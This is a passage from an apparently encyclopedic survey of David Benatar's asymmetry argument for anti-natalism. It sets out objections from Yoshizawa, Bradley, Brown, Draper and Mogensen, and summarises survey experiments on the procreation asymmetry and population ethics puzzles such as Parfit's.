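Yoshizawa raises a problem that doesn't require a rival principle. All four judgements are about people whose lives are happy or miserable as a whole, but Benatar applies the basic asymmetry to the pains and pleasures within a life. We have to combine the parts of a life into a judgement about the whole, and Yoshizawa argues that the result depends on when we do it.

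Suppose Ada's life contains 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and Clara's contains 2 of good and 5 of bad. Benatar compares each part of a life with its absence and then combines the results. Ada's 1 unit of bad counts against creating her and her 10 units of good don't count in favour of it, so existing harms her, just as it harms Clara. This implies a duty not to create Ada, but most people think her parents may have her or not. It also implies two things that hardly anyone believes: that a couple who decide against having a happy child should feel relieved for the child's sake, and that we may be pleased that the island is empty.

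We could instead judge each life as a whole and only then apply the asymmetry. Clara's life is miserable, so its presence would be bad and its absence is good. Ada's life is happy, so its presence would be good and its absence is not bad. We then have a duty not to create Clara and no duty either way about Ada, as most people believe, and the other three judgements also follow. But existing no longer harms Ada. Yoshizawa concludes that Benatar faces a dilemma, because the four judgements support the asymmetry only if it applies to whole lives, not to their parts, and then it doesn't lead to anti-natalism.

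The first half of this dilemma is slightly overstated. Benatar's judgement about duties is only that we have no duty to create happy people, which is compatible with a duty *not* to create them. His other judgements are also compatible with stronger claims. For example, we need not grieve for absent islanders if we ought to be glad that they are absent. So when Benatar applies his asymmetry to pains and pleasures, it does imply the four judgements as he states them, but it also implies further claims that most people reject. The whole-life version implies the judgements without those further claims, so it explains what people think better than the version Benatar's argument requires to be the best explanation.

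Benatar suggested in reply to Yoshizawa that ordinary people think about procreation imprecisely, so a principle might explain their thinking without matching it exactly. On this view, applying the principle precisely leads to anti-natalism. Yoshizawa answers that we could overlook the mismatch only if no other equally good explanation avoided it.

Tim Bayne had already suggested that the real asymmetry is between good and bad lives. In his view, we should welcome the absence of a miserable life, but there is nothing bad about the absence of a happy one. Benatar objected that this restates the judgement about duties. Yoshizawa finds the objection uncharitable, because Bayne uses a claim about value to explain a claim about duty. Benatar also said that all explanations must stop somewhere and that his goes deeper than Bayne's. That reply doesn't work against Yoshizawa, whose explanation uses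 Benatar's own asymmetry and adds only an ordinary judgement of how well a life goes. Yoshizawa returned to the subject in *The Wrong Inference to the Best Explanation for Anti-Natalism* (2025).

The order of the steps also helps explain why Harrison and Boonin reach opposite conclusions from similar principles. Harrison counts anyone who suffers any harm as a victim. Boonin first asks whether existing serves the person's interests on balance, and only then looks for someone who is worse off.

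Even the whole-life version could favour an empty population. If happy lives count for nothing and miserable ones count against a world, then a world containing Ada, Bruno and Clara is worse than an empty one because Clara is miserable. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues mention philosophers who have argued in this way that the procreation asymmetry favours human extinction, since some future people will almost certainly be miserable. Others dispute this argument, which relies on the misery of particular lives rather than on Benatar's claim that existence harms us all.

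### Whether people make these judgements

Spurrett denied that the judgement about duties is widely accepted. Many religious people believe that God told us to be fruitful and multiply, and some nationalists think their compatriots ought to have children for the nation. Benatar replied that these people are not talking about what we owe to the children themselves. He added that almost all philosophers who have written about future people accept the judgement.

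Spurrett also pointed out that people do talk of having a child for the child's sake. Benatar replied that people also address the dead directly in death notices, and that doing so is still strange. He expects people who reflect on creating a child for its own sake to notice something odd about the idea, even if they can't say what.

This is partly an empirical claim. If most people do not make the four judgements, they do not need a principle to explain them, and Benatar would first have to persuade them to accept the judgements. The basic asymmetry might still be true. Even if everyone made the judgements, everyone might be mistaken, or the whole-life version might explain the judgements better than the basic asymmetry does.

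The economist Dean Spears ran some of the first experiments on the procreation asymmetry, reported in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019). Spears recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Participants read about a happy couple with two children who are deciding whether to conceive another. They then said whether certain facts should count as an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or neither. One fact was that the child would have an especially good life, and another was that the child's life would be especially bad and not worth living. Other facts, such as that the child would be very good at sports, were included to help participants get used to an unusual task. A second study asked only about the good and bad lives and used a nine-point scale. Spears excluded the roughly 10% of participants who gave perverse answers, such as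 that a good life counted against having the child.

| | First study (232 people) | Second study (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the good life and the bad life matter | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the bad life matters | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the good life matters | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither matters | 8.6% | 7.0% |

Only the people in the second row gave the answers that a strict procreation asymmetry implies. The results count most against Benatar's judgement about prospective beneficence, because nearly four in five people treated the child's good life as a reason to have the child, although they could have called it irrelevant. They count less against his judgement about duties, because someone can have a reason to do something without a duty to do it, and Spears did not ask about duties.

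In a further study with 426 people, Spears described the child's future life by its place on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. With each step up the ladder, the share of people who counted the child's quality of life as a reason to have the child rose by about 5 percentage points, and the share who counted it as a reason against fell by about 9. People may therefore give more weight to bad lives than to good ones, which would be a weaker kind of asymmetry. Spears is cautious about this because nobody knows whether the steps on the ladder are equally large.

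Spears also looked at the effect of reflection. In the first study, about 80% of those who considered the bad life first said that both lives mattered, compared with 68% of those who considered the good life first. The difference came mainly from people who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three sums with tempting wrong answers. Spears suggests that some people are drawn to the procreation asymmetry at first and abandon it when they think harder. Benatar expects reflection to have the opposite effect. But when Spears had a random half of the participants in the ladder study take the test beforehand, taking it had only a borderline effect on how much good lives counted (*p* = 0.077). Solving sums is also not quite the sort of reflection that Benatar has in mind.

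Caviola and colleagues asked more directly about the value of adding a person. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then the same world with one extra person who was either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. They rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one, so the two ratings were about equally far from 4. The researchers had expected the unhappy person to make more difference.

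In a second experiment with 369 people, the world either started empty or already contained ten billion neutral people. Each participant considered either a happy or an unhappy person, then a neutral one.

| Person added | Average rating, empty world | Average rating, world of ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Neutral | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| Extremely unhappy | 2.38 | 3.14 |

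The middle column compares an empty population with a population of one. On average, participants thought one blissful person better than nobody by about as much as they thought one wretched person worse than nobody. If they had accepted the procreation asymmetry, the blissful person should have scored about 4. Participants could also say that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, but fewer than 2% did.

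These questions are about whether the *world* is better, but Benatar's claim is about what is better for the person. Someone could give the happy person a 7 and still agree with him that she gains nothing by existing. They would find it harder to agree with him about the uninhabited island, since they think a happy islander would improve things.

A reader of *The psychology of population ethics*, an online post about this research, raised the further doubt that people who say it is good to add a happy person may be thinking of the parents or society. This could well have affected some answers, but it less plausibly explains the results for the empty world, where nobody else could benefit. Spears tested this with another 264 people. He told half of them to assume that everyone except the baby would be just as well off either way, and it made no difference to their answers.

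### How much weight popular opinion can bear

Two experts evaluated the work of Caviola and colleagues for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, and David Reinstein summarised their reports. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, was only weakly confident that people reject the procreation asymmetry. He expected people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose and on whether they had seen what their judgements imply. The other evaluator, who was anonymous, objected to describing an average as what "people believe", because the average of conflicting moral views may be a view that nobody holds. This evaluator also doubted that such surveys could settle what is actually valuable. Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none.

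One result from Caviola and colleagues suggests that we should be careful about inferring people's exact views from their answers. They asked some of the 789 participants in an experiment for the ideal size of a civilisation in which everyone is unhappy. The obvious answer is zero, but the median answer was 100. The researchers could not explain this, though they suggested that participants might value things other than welfare.

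Spears draws a bolder conclusion from his results, using the psychologist Joshua Greene's argument that we should distrust our gut reactions to problems that neither evolution nor experience has prepared us for. Deciding how many people there should be is surely such a problem. If careful thought weakens support for the procreation asymmetry, that would give us some reason to discount the intuition behind it. But Spears accepts that this inference needs a moral premise as well as the data, and his evidence about reflection is fairly weak.

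Benatar could dismiss all these surveys, as he dismissed Spurrett's examples, on the grounds that the participants have not thought seriously about the subject. He would then have to rely on the agreement of philosophers, whom neither Spears nor Caviola and colleagues surveyed. Most philosophers who accept the judgement about duties reject anti-natalism, so their agreement supports the whole-life version of the asymmetry at least as well as it supports Benatar's.

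Most of these experiments describe lives that are simply good or bad, so they don't show whether people apply an asymmetry to whole lives or to the pains and pleasures within them. Another set of experiments by Caviola and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They divided 474 people into two groups, and asked one group what share of a population would have to be extremely happy, with the rest extremely unhappy, for it to be better that this world existed than not. The average answer was about 76%. The other group imagined that everybody was happy some of the time and unhappy the rest, and said on average that people would need to be happy about 75% of the time.

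The researchers had compared the happiness to falling in love and the unhappiness to being tortured, and torture may be more intense. In a later version with 278 people, the happiness and unhappiness were both mild, and participants had to accept that they were equally intense. The averages fell to 62% of people and 60% of the time, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Most people still seemed to give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. Bruers thinks the wording might explain this. If the researchers had asked what would make the world *worse* than nothing, participants might have demanded an equally large majority of unhappy people.

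Whichever reading is correct, these answers are very far from Benatar's. If the pleasures in a life are no advantage over never existing, then neither 60% nor 99% happiness makes existing better, and even at 100% he would be indifferent between the two.

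## Whether the argument is logically sound

Surveys and rival explanations bear on whether Benatar's four claims about pain and pleasure are true. Someone who accepts all four can still ask whether they are consistent with each other and whether they imply that it is better never to exist.

Spelled out, the step that Benatar takes from the four claims to his conclusion is:

- With respect to pain, never existing is better than existing.
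- With respect to pleasure, existing is not better than never existing.
- If one outcome is better than another in some respect, and the other is better in no respect, the one is better overall.
- So never existing is better than existing.

Ben Bradley and Campbell Brown attack the line about pleasure, which they think Benatar can't assert without contradicting himself or breaking the ordinary rules of comparison. Kaila Draper and Andreas Mogensen attack the third line, the combining rule. That rule sounds like common sense, perhaps because we tend to hear "not better" as "equally good or worse".

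### The meaning of "good"

In *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* (2010), Bradley argues that Benatar's claim about pleasure conflicts with what "good" and "better" mean. If pleasure is good and its absence is not, then pleasure must be better than its absence. He suggests, admittedly uncharitably, that nobody really understands Benatar's asymmetry, because anyone who did would see that it is incoherent. He states the objection in terms of value in general rather than value for a person, but expects the same logic to hold for both.

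Bradley's case relies on two definitions of "good" in terms of "better". According to Albert Brogan and G. H. von Wright, something is good if and only if it is better than its not being so. Suppose a couple are thinking of conceiving a child, John. If it is good that John has some pleasure, then by this definition it is better that he has it than that he doesn't. But Benatar denies this when John doesn't have the pleasure because he never exists.

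Draper reports Benatar's answer that, to be good, the pleasure only has to be better than the kind of absence that deprives somebody. John's pleasure is better than John existing without it, and Benatar thinks that is enough to make it good. We sometimes use the word this way. It is good that a lifeboat carries biscuits, compared with being in a lifeboat that has none, but passengers who never had to leave the ship haven't missed anything. The answer does change the definition, because "John has some pleasure" is false both if he never exists and if he exists and is bored. Still, a definition of "good" that distinguishes these two cases doesn't seem unreasonable.

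Benatar's answer helps less with the other definition, from Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa, because that definition does not mention absences. They call a state of affairs good if it is better than some indifferent state, meaning one that is neither good nor bad. Two states have the *same value* if neither is better than the other. From this they derive the theorem that anything good is better than anything that is not good. If we call the good state *p* and the other state *q*, the reasoning is roughly as follows.

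1. Since *p* is good, it is better than some indifferent state, *i*.
2. Since *q* is not good, it is not better than *i*.
3. So either *i* is better than *q*, or *i* and *q* have the same value.
4. Either way, *p* is better than *q*, because *p* is better than *i*.

The pleasure John has if he exists must be better than the absence of that pleasure if he never exists. Benatar can hardly avoid this conclusion by calling the absence good, since he thinks it is intrinsically neutral.

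Bradley also argues in the other direction. Benatar denies that John's pleasure is better than its absence, and presumably he doesn't think the absence is better either. By Chisholm and Sosa's definition, the two then have the same value. But the absence is not good, so the pleasure can't be good either, which contradicts one of Benatar's four claims.

Yoshizawa agrees that it is incoherent to say that something good is not better than something that is not bad. To be fair to Benatar, he talks about "advantages" instead, since this word has a less strict logic than "better". But this only postpones the difficulty, because Benatar wants to conclude that it is *better* never to exist, so he eventually has to move from claims about advantages back to claims about what is better.

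Bradley considers two replies Benatar might make. One is that when John never exists, the absence of his pleasure has no value, not even zero, because it is not a state that any person is in. But the same is true of the absence of John's pain. If neither absence has a value, the absence of pain is no better than the pain, and never existing loses the advantage Benatar claims for it.

The other way is to say that pleasure and its absence are incomparable. Then neither is better, but they don't have the same value, and the derivation above fails at its third step. Bradley has fair complaints about this move. He notes that Benatar doesn't discuss incomparability, and he sees no reason, apart from saving the asymmetry, why John's pleasure should be incomparable with its absence when his pain is not. He also doubts that absences have their own distinct kind of value.

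Bradley's remaining objection to incomparability is weaker. He thinks pleasure must be comparable with its absence if the absence of pleasure is comparable with the absence of pain, the absence of pain with pain, and pain with pleasure. But comparability isn't transitive. A week in Rome and a week in the mountains might be incomparable even though each is better than a week in hospital. In the same way, pleasure and its absence might both be better than pain without being comparable with each other.

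Bradley's objection seems to succeed if "not better" means "equally good or worse", but not if it can mean "incomparable". He accepts that the usual definitions of "good" would need refining to allow for incomparable outcomes. But he argues that Benatar can't just reject those definitions, because Benatar needs some account of how to get from "good" and "bad" to "better". Bradley thinks that until someone supplies one, we should say that existing is better in one way and worse in another, and that a life with more good than bad is worth starting.

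### Jemima's three worlds

Brown asks how Benatar would rank whole worlds from one person's point of view. Benatar mostly describes things as good, bad or not bad, so Brown (2011), in *Better never to have been believed*, restates the view as two principles about what is better for someone:

- If the person exists in both worlds, the pleasure and the pain both count.
- If the person exists in only one of the worlds, or in neither, only the pain counts.

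Brown applied these principles to a person called Jemima. In world A she doesn't exist, in world B she exists but feels neither pleasure nor pain, and in world C she exists and feels only pleasure. There is no pain in any of them, so the principle for people who exist in only one of the two worlds being compared makes B and C each as good for her as A. But Jemima exists in both B and C, so her pleasure counts when we compare those two, and C is better for her. He says this is too much like claiming that Claire is taller than Bob although both are the same height as Anne.

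Benatar replied in *Still Better Never to Have Been* that Brown had misunderstood him. On his view A and B are not equally good, because never existing is better than existing without pleasure or pain. Brown accepted the correction and changed the example, as a footnote in his original paper had already suggested. In the new version, Jemima has some pleasure and no pain in world B*, and more pleasure and no pain in world C*. If we give her 10 units of pleasure in B* and 1,000 in C*, the comparisons are:

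| Worlds compared | What counts | Which is better for Jemima |
|---|---|---|
| A and B* | Only pain (none in either) | Equally good |
| A and C* | Only pain (none in either) | Equally good |
| B* and C* | Pleasure and pain | C* |

Benatar can't easily say that Brown has misunderstood him. He wrote that we should be indifferent between never existing and a life with only good in it, and the lives in B* and C* both seem to contain only good. He could deny that C* is better than B*, but then a hundred times as much pleasure would not benefit Jemima, a result Brown thinks is bad enough.

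This breaks the rule that "equally good" is *transitive*. If B* and A are equally good, and A and C* are equally good, then B* and C* should be equally good. Brown states the problem using the relation "at least as good as". Two worlds are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and one is better if only it is at least as good as the other. On Benatar's comparisons, B* is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as C*, so transitivity requires B* to be at least as good as C*. That is impossible if C* is better than B*.

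Benatar's correction also has an odd consequence. If Jemima feels nothing, her life is worse than never existing. A little pleasure makes the two equal, but no amount of additional pleasure makes her life better than never existing.

Some philosophers deny that betterness is transitive. Brown mentions a well-known sequence of painful experiences that begins with two years of torture and ends with a mild hangnail lasting for an extremely long time. Each experience is slightly less intense than the one before but lasts much longer. Each step seems to make things no better, yet the torture seems worse than the hangnail. Examples like this rely on many small differences adding up to a large one. Jemima's case has only three worlds, with no gradual series between them, so someone could accept the hangnail example and still find Benatar's comparisons baffling.

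The trouble gets worse if we add other people. Brown adds Kieren and Leanne, who also feel no pain. In his table everyone has 0 or 1 units of pleasure, but the table below adds one unit to each figure so that Benatar's point about lives without pleasure doesn't apply.

| | Jemima | Kieren | Leanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| World 2 | 1 | 2 | – |
| World 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

Kieren exists in both World 1 and World 2 and is better off in World 2. Jemima and Leanne each exist in only one of these two worlds and feel no pain, so on Benatar's view the worlds are equally good for them. If a world is better when it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, World 2 is better than World 1. By the same reasoning, World 3 is better than World 2 because it is better for Jemima, and World 1 is better than World 3 because it is better for Leanne. Whichever of the three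 worlds we choose, another is better. Someone who chose World 1 from the three would also have to switch to World 2 if World 3 became unavailable, although they had not wanted World 3.

Benatar's argument is only about what is better for each person, so he might reject the principle that takes us from this to what is better overall. That would deal with the cycle but not with Jemima's three worlds, where nobody else exists.

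### Six statements that cannot all be true

Brown generalises the problem in a way that covers other views too. He lists six statements about the lives Jemima could have, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. Some of these lives are worse for her than never existing.
2. Not all of them are worse.
3. If some but not all of them are worse, then at least one is at least as good as never existing.
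4. For any life she could have, there is a better one.
5. If one thing is better than another, and that is at least as good as something else, then the one is also better than the something else.
6. None of these lives is better for her than never existing.

The first three statements imply that some life is at least as good for Jemima as never existing. The fourth implies that another life is better still, and with the fifth it follows that this better life is better for her than never existing. This contradicts the sixth, that no life is better for her than never existing. Benatar wants to say that existing can harm us but never benefit us, so he needs the first and last statements and has to give up one of the others. The table shows, for each of the six, what we would have to believe if we rejected it.

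| Statement rejected | What we would have to believe |
|---|---|
| 1 | Even a life of constant agony is not worse for Jemima than never existing |
| 2 | Even a long life of pure pleasure is worse for her than never existing |
| 3 | Miserable lives are worse than never existing, and all other lives are incomparable with it |
| 4 | There is some life that nothing could improve |
| 5 | "At least as good as" is not transitive |
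| 6 | Some lives are better for her than never existing |

Brown thinks that Benatar's comparisons commit him to rejecting the fifth statement, and that this is the worst one to reject. The philosopher Christoph Fehige had already rejected the fourth. On his view, what matters is having no frustrated preferences, so a life with few desires, all of them satisfied, is as good as a life can be. The equivalent view about pleasure and pain is that only avoiding pain matters. That view is consistent, but Brown finds it grossly implausible that pleasure never makes a life better.

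Brown rejects the first statement. He thinks that how good a world is for Jemima depends on how things are for her in it, so a world without her cannot be better or worse for her than any other. He admits that this view is uncomfortable too. If a couple knowingly create a child who suffers terribly, he has to say that they have done wrong and made the world worse without making things worse for the child.

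That leaves the third statement. Brown thinks it would be arbitrary to call every happy life incomparable with never existing while saying that miserable lives are worse, much as Bradley thought it arbitrary to treat pleasure and pain differently. Draper tries to give a reason for the different treatment.

### Pleasure with conditional value

Draper accepts all four of Benatar's claims and traces them to a deeper difference between pain and pleasure. A person's pain has *unconditional* disvalue, so it counts against an outcome whether or not that person ever exists. A person's pleasure has only *conditional* value, which depends on the person existing at some time. If Ada exists, her pleasure is good and being deprived of it would be bad for her, but if she never exists, her pleasure has no value and its absence is no loss.

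This makes it hard to rank Ada's existing against her never existing, because the standards we should use depend on which of the two happens. Draper describes two ways of dealing with this:

- Under the *shared-standards-only* approach, we use only the standards that apply in both outcomes. Ada's pain counts in both and her pleasure counts in only one, so we ignore the pleasure and conclude that never existing is better.
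- Under the *all-standards-are-equal* approach, we rank the outcomes by each set of standards separately. If the rankings agree, we accept the result, and if they disagree, the outcomes are incomparable.

If never existing counts as zero on both sets of standards, the second approach gives these results for Ada (10 units of good and 1 of bad) and Clara (2 of good and 5 of bad):

| | Standards if she exists | Standards if she never exists | Verdict |
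|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 − 1 = 9, so existing is better | −1, so never existing is better | Incomparable |
| Clara | 2 − 5 = −3, so never existing is better | −5, so never existing is better | Never existing is better |

Clara's life is worse than never existing on either set of standards. Ada's is neither worse nor better than never existing. According to Draper, Ada's pleasure *undercuts* the reason not to create her, so her pain no longer supports preferring that she never exist. If pleasure had unconditional value, it would outweigh that reason instead. Never existing can therefore be better in one respect and worse in none without being better overall, so the combining rule fails even though Benatar's four claims are true.

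Draper prefers the all-standards-are-equal approach mainly because, unlike the shared-standards-only approach, it is consistent with a common-sense judgement that if the good in someone's life far exceeds the bad, it would not be better for them never to have been. Benatar will reject this judgement, since it is more or less the denial of his conclusion. But Draper can show that Benatar's argument is incomplete even if Benatar never accepts the judgement. If there is a coherent way of ranking outcomes on which the four claims are true and the conclusion is false, the claims do not establish the conclusion by themselves.

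Draper adds that we can't rationally favour one set of standards while either might still apply. This is a better reason to offer an anti-natalist, because it doesn't assume that happy lives are worth starting. When we are deciding whether to create someone, the standards that both outcomes share are just the standards that apply if the person never exists. Using only the shared standards may sound impartial, but it amounts to judging Ada's life as if she were not going to have it. Benatar told Metz that it makes no sense to judge the absence of a never-existing person's pleasure by the standards we use for people who exist. Draper could agree, and reply that it makes no more sense to judge an existing person's pleasure by the standards for someone who never exists.

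Draper discusses outcomes that are both still possible, but once Ada is alive, only one of them is. If she should then use the standards of the world she is in, she ought to judge that existing is better for her than never having existed. That would be even further from Benatar's conclusion, which is supposed to be true of people who already exist.

Benatar can't rely on his four judgements about creating people, because Draper's view explains them too. Clara's life would be worse than never existing, so we have a duty not to create her and could regret having done so. Ada's life would not be better than never existing, so we have no duty to create her, and it is strange to say we are creating her for her benefit. Draper's view also avoids the implication that troubled Yoshizawa, that creating Ada harms her. However, Draper finds it extremely puzzling that pleasure should have conditional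 value if the disvalue of pain is unconditional, and doesn't claim to have solved this puzzle. Someone who thought this difference arbitrary in Benatar's argument may well think it arbitrary in Draper's.

### Greedy neutrality

In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) reaches a similar result without any theory of why pleasure and pain differ. He targets a version of the combining rule that Johann Frick named the *Decomposition Principle*, on which combining something bad with something neutral always gives something bad. If "neutral" means "worth exactly zero", this is arithmetic, since −1 + 0 is −1. But Brown's example suggests that "neutral" can't mean this. If 10 and 1,000 units of pure pleasure were both exactly as good for Jemima as never existing, they would be exactly as good as each other. So Benatar has good reason to say that pleasure is neutral in the sense of being incomparable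 with its absence, and then the arithmetic no longer applies.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, had noticed what follows from this. His example about whole populations assumes that adding someone with a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The numbers in it are lifetime utilities.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5 | – |
| Two unequal people | 5 | 1 |
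| Two equal people | 4 | 4 |

The two unequal people are not worse than the one person, because the only difference is an additional good life. The two equal people are better than the two unequal people, because the same people exist, total welfare is higher and nobody is worse off than anyone else. So the two equal people are not worse than the one person. If they were, the one person would also be better than the two unequal people, which contradicts the first claim.

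Yet when we go from one person to two equal people, only two things change. The first person loses one unit, which is bad, and someone else gets a good life, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral change has cancelled the bad one. Broome calls this kind of neutrality *greedy*, because it can swallow up bad things. He finds it so strange that he concludes adding good lives is not neutral. Others, including Frick, would rather give up the Decomposition Principle.

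Mogensen then applies the same reasoning within a single life. Davina may live for two periods, and he gives her level of wellbeing in each:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| D | Doesn't exist | Doesn't exist |
| E* | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | −1 |

In E, Davina has a blissful period followed by one of minor suffering. Benatar holds that her suffering makes E worse than D in one respect and that her bliss does not make it better in any respect, so he concludes that E is worse for her overall. But E* contains only good, so he accepts that D is not better for Davina than E*, as with Jemima's life in B*.

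E also seems better for her than E*. She loses two units in the second period but gains four in the first. Southan points out in *Summary*, a plain-language account of Mogensen's paper, that most of us would accept a little pain for a lot more pleasure. Suppose Benatar is right that D is better than E. Since E is better than E*, D must also be better than E*. But Benatar has denied this. So D is not better than E, and coming into existence does not harm Davina, even though she suffers.

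Mogensen thinks that Benatar should therefore reject the Decomposition Principle and, with it, his anti-natalism. The argument needs only a modest assumption about trade-offs within a life. Benatar could try to deny that the bliss makes up for the suffering, but in his reply to Weinberg he allows that it may be reasonable to balance harms against benefits within a life, and he gives priority to avoiding harm only in decisions about creating a life. Davina exists in both E and E*, so the comparison between them concerns trade-offs within a life.

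Insisting that E* and D are exactly equal in value would not help Benatar. If E is better than E*, and E* is exactly as good as D, then E is better than D, and Davina benefits from a life that includes suffering. If E* and D are incomparable, E is merely not worse than D. Benatar needs to show that Davina is harmed by existing, and neither result shows this.

The example is consistent with the ordinary view that very bad lives harm the people who live them, but not with Benatar's view that a single pin-prick is enough. If Davina's second period were −500, her life would not be better than E*, and we could consistently say that D was better.

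### Getting from the four claims to the conclusion

A defender has to add a rule for combining the comparisons of pain and pleasure, and a reason to accept it, to reach "better never to have been". Even *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry*, which defends the argument as basically correct, holds that it needs refining. Either the Decomposition Principle or Draper's shared-standards-only approach would supply such a rule. But the defender needs a reason to accept the rule other than that it delivers the conclusion, and still has to deal with Jemima and Davina.

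In Davina's case, this means rejecting one of two judgements. The defender can deny that E is better than E*, perhaps because only pain matters, as in the view that Brown compares to Fehige's. That ranking is consistent, and it implies that every life with any pain is worse than never existing. But it also implies that Davina's bliss has no value for her even when she exists, so the defender must give up the claim that pleasure is good.

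Alternatively, the defender can say that D is better than E*, although E* contains no suffering. They could support this with Benatar's claim that the absence of pleasure is bad if it deprives somebody. In E* Davina exists and has much less pleasure than she might have had, so perhaps her life does contain something bad. Suppose the most she could enjoy is 10 units of pleasure in each period, and we score a life by how far it falls short of this.

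| | Shortfall in first period | Shortfall in second period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None, since nobody is deprived | None, since nobody is deprived | 0 |
| E* | 9 | 9 | −18 |
| E | 5 | 11 | −16 |

Now E is better than E*, and D is better than both. By the same method, C* is better for Jemima than B*, and A is better than either unless C* is perfect. These rankings don't violate transitivity. On this method, a perfect life is exactly as good as never existing, which fits Benatar's remark about lives containing only good, if he meant perfect lives. The method also fits his reply to Brown that existing without pleasure or pain is worse than never existing.

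This seems to be the most promising repair, but the defender would have to argue for it. It requires a limit to how good a life could be, because the shortfall has no definite size if a better life is always possible, as Brown believes. It also treats pleasure as something that only makes up a shortfall, like Sick's capacity for quick recovery. Someone who thinks Davina's bliss is good in itself, and not just a smaller deprivation, has no reason to score her life this way.

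## From harm to each person to an empty world

Suppose Benatar is right that coming into existence harms each of us. It still doesn't follow that the best number of people is zero, because an outcome can be bad for someone and yet better overall. To get from the harm to an empty world, we need at least three more premises:

1. Adding people whom existence harms makes an outcome worse, other things being equal.
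2. What those people do for others does not make up for the harm.
3. Nothing else of value in a populated world makes up for it either.

Benatar discusses all of these in his book's chapter on population and extinction. He thinks there should be "zero" people, and that even one would have been too many. By the estimate he uses, more than 106 billion people have already lived, so the most he can recommend now is that there be no more.

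To turn harms to individuals into a ranking of populations, Benatar suggests revising the total and average views so that the aim is the least unhappiness instead of the most happiness. The average view ranks populations by their average wellbeing. Both revised views favour an empty population, which contains no unhappiness. A population of people who were never unhappy would tie with it, and Benatar says only that, in the real world, zero unhappiness requires zero people. Simon Knutsson also arrives at an ideal population of zero, because he holds that adding beings never makes things better in itself. He does not first argue that existence harms each of them.

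Some people think a world without humans would be worse because it would lack moral agents and rational thought and be less diverse. Benatar attributes this view to self-importance. He asks whether the world is better for having six-legged animals, and whether seven-legged ones would improve it further. He adds that even if moral agency and diversity are valuable, they are very unlikely to outweigh the vast suffering that comes with human life.

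This last reply relies on his pessimism. In a world of Lucky Children, where each person has a million units of pleasure and 100 of pain, there would be little suffering to outweigh. If such people's existence had even modest impersonal value, their world could be better than an empty one. So the conclusion about an empty world applies as widely as the asymmetry only if we also deny that people's existence has impersonal value.

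### Parfit's populations

Benatar thinks his conclusion solves some well-known puzzles from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a population, A, of ten billion people with equally blissful lives. A+ contains the same people and ten billion others, whose lives are good but not nearly as good. In B, twenty billion people have lives slightly worse than the best in A+ but much better than the worst. Z is an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. With some invented numbers, the populations might look like this:

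| | People (billions) | Good and bad in each life | Total utility (billions) | Average utility | Total bad (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 105 and 5 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| A+ | 10 | 105 and 5 | 1,500 | 75 | 250 |
| | 10 more | 70 and 20 | | | |
| B | 20 | 90 and 10 | 1,600 | 80 | 200 |
| Z | 10,000 | 31 and 30 | 10,000 | 1 | 300,000 |
| Nobody | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

The total view ranks Z highest, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view avoids this, but it ranks A+ below A only because the added people are less happy than the others. Parfit found this implausible. The average view implies that adding a billion people with lives almost as blissful as Adam and Eve's would make the world worse, and that we should study how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to have children.

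But B seems better than A+, because it has more wellbeing, shared equally. So if A+ is not worse than A, it is hard to say that B is worse than A. If we repeat this reasoning with ever larger populations, we seem to end up at Z.

Benatar stops this at the first step by ranking A+ below A, since A+ harms ten billion more people. If we go by the total bad, as in the last column, the order from best to worst is nobody, A, B, A+, Z. He agrees with the average view that it would have been better to add nobody to Adam and Eve, though for a different reason. But he rejects that view because it implies that we should create people whenever they would raise the average.

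He also notes that philosophers have rejected theories for implying that there should be no more people. He thinks that once we have an independent argument for this conclusion, implying it counts in a theory's favour. That is fair, but the conclusion can't then be much more convincing than the argument for it.

Draper points out that Benatar's ranking doesn't depend on the new people being less happy than Adam and Eve. Even if their lives were more blissful, so that the average rose, Benatar would have to say that adding them made things worse, which Draper finds rather absurd. Benatar can reply that these lives would be worth continuing but not worth starting. Draper thinks this distinction doesn't help, because we find it plausible that adding lives in which the good far outweighs the bad can't make an outcome worse, whether or not we call those lives worth starting.

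In another of Draper's cases, the people in Z feel only a little pleasure and no pain, while the people in A feel great pleasure and some pain. Nothing harms the people in Z, so Benatar has to rank Z above A and therefore faces his own version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

Benatar had anticipated such cases and doubted that they make sense. He argued that a long life with very little pleasure would also contain tedium, which is bad, and that if the life were short, its shortness would be bad. He also asked how a life with nothing bad in it could be only *barely* worth continuing. If the lives in Z are quite good, preferring Z to A is no longer repugnant, even if it is mistaken.

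Draper replies that if we can imagine beings who never feel pain, we can also imagine them spending much of their time feeling nothing in particular. On short lives, Draper thinks Benatar confuses a lack of good things with the presence of something bad. This seems right if we count only pain and other positive evils. Benatar would do better to count missed pleasure as a harm to those who exist, as we do when we score lives by how far they fall short of perfection. Z would then be much worse than A, because the people in Z miss out on a great deal.

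### What Rawls's parties would choose

The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose in an *original position*, where they do not know who they will turn out to be. He thought they would choose *maximin*, the principle of making the worst-off position as good as possible. As long as people have children, some will have lives not worth continuing. The only sure way to prevent this is to have no children, so Benatar, like several earlier writers, concludes that maximin favours a population of zero.

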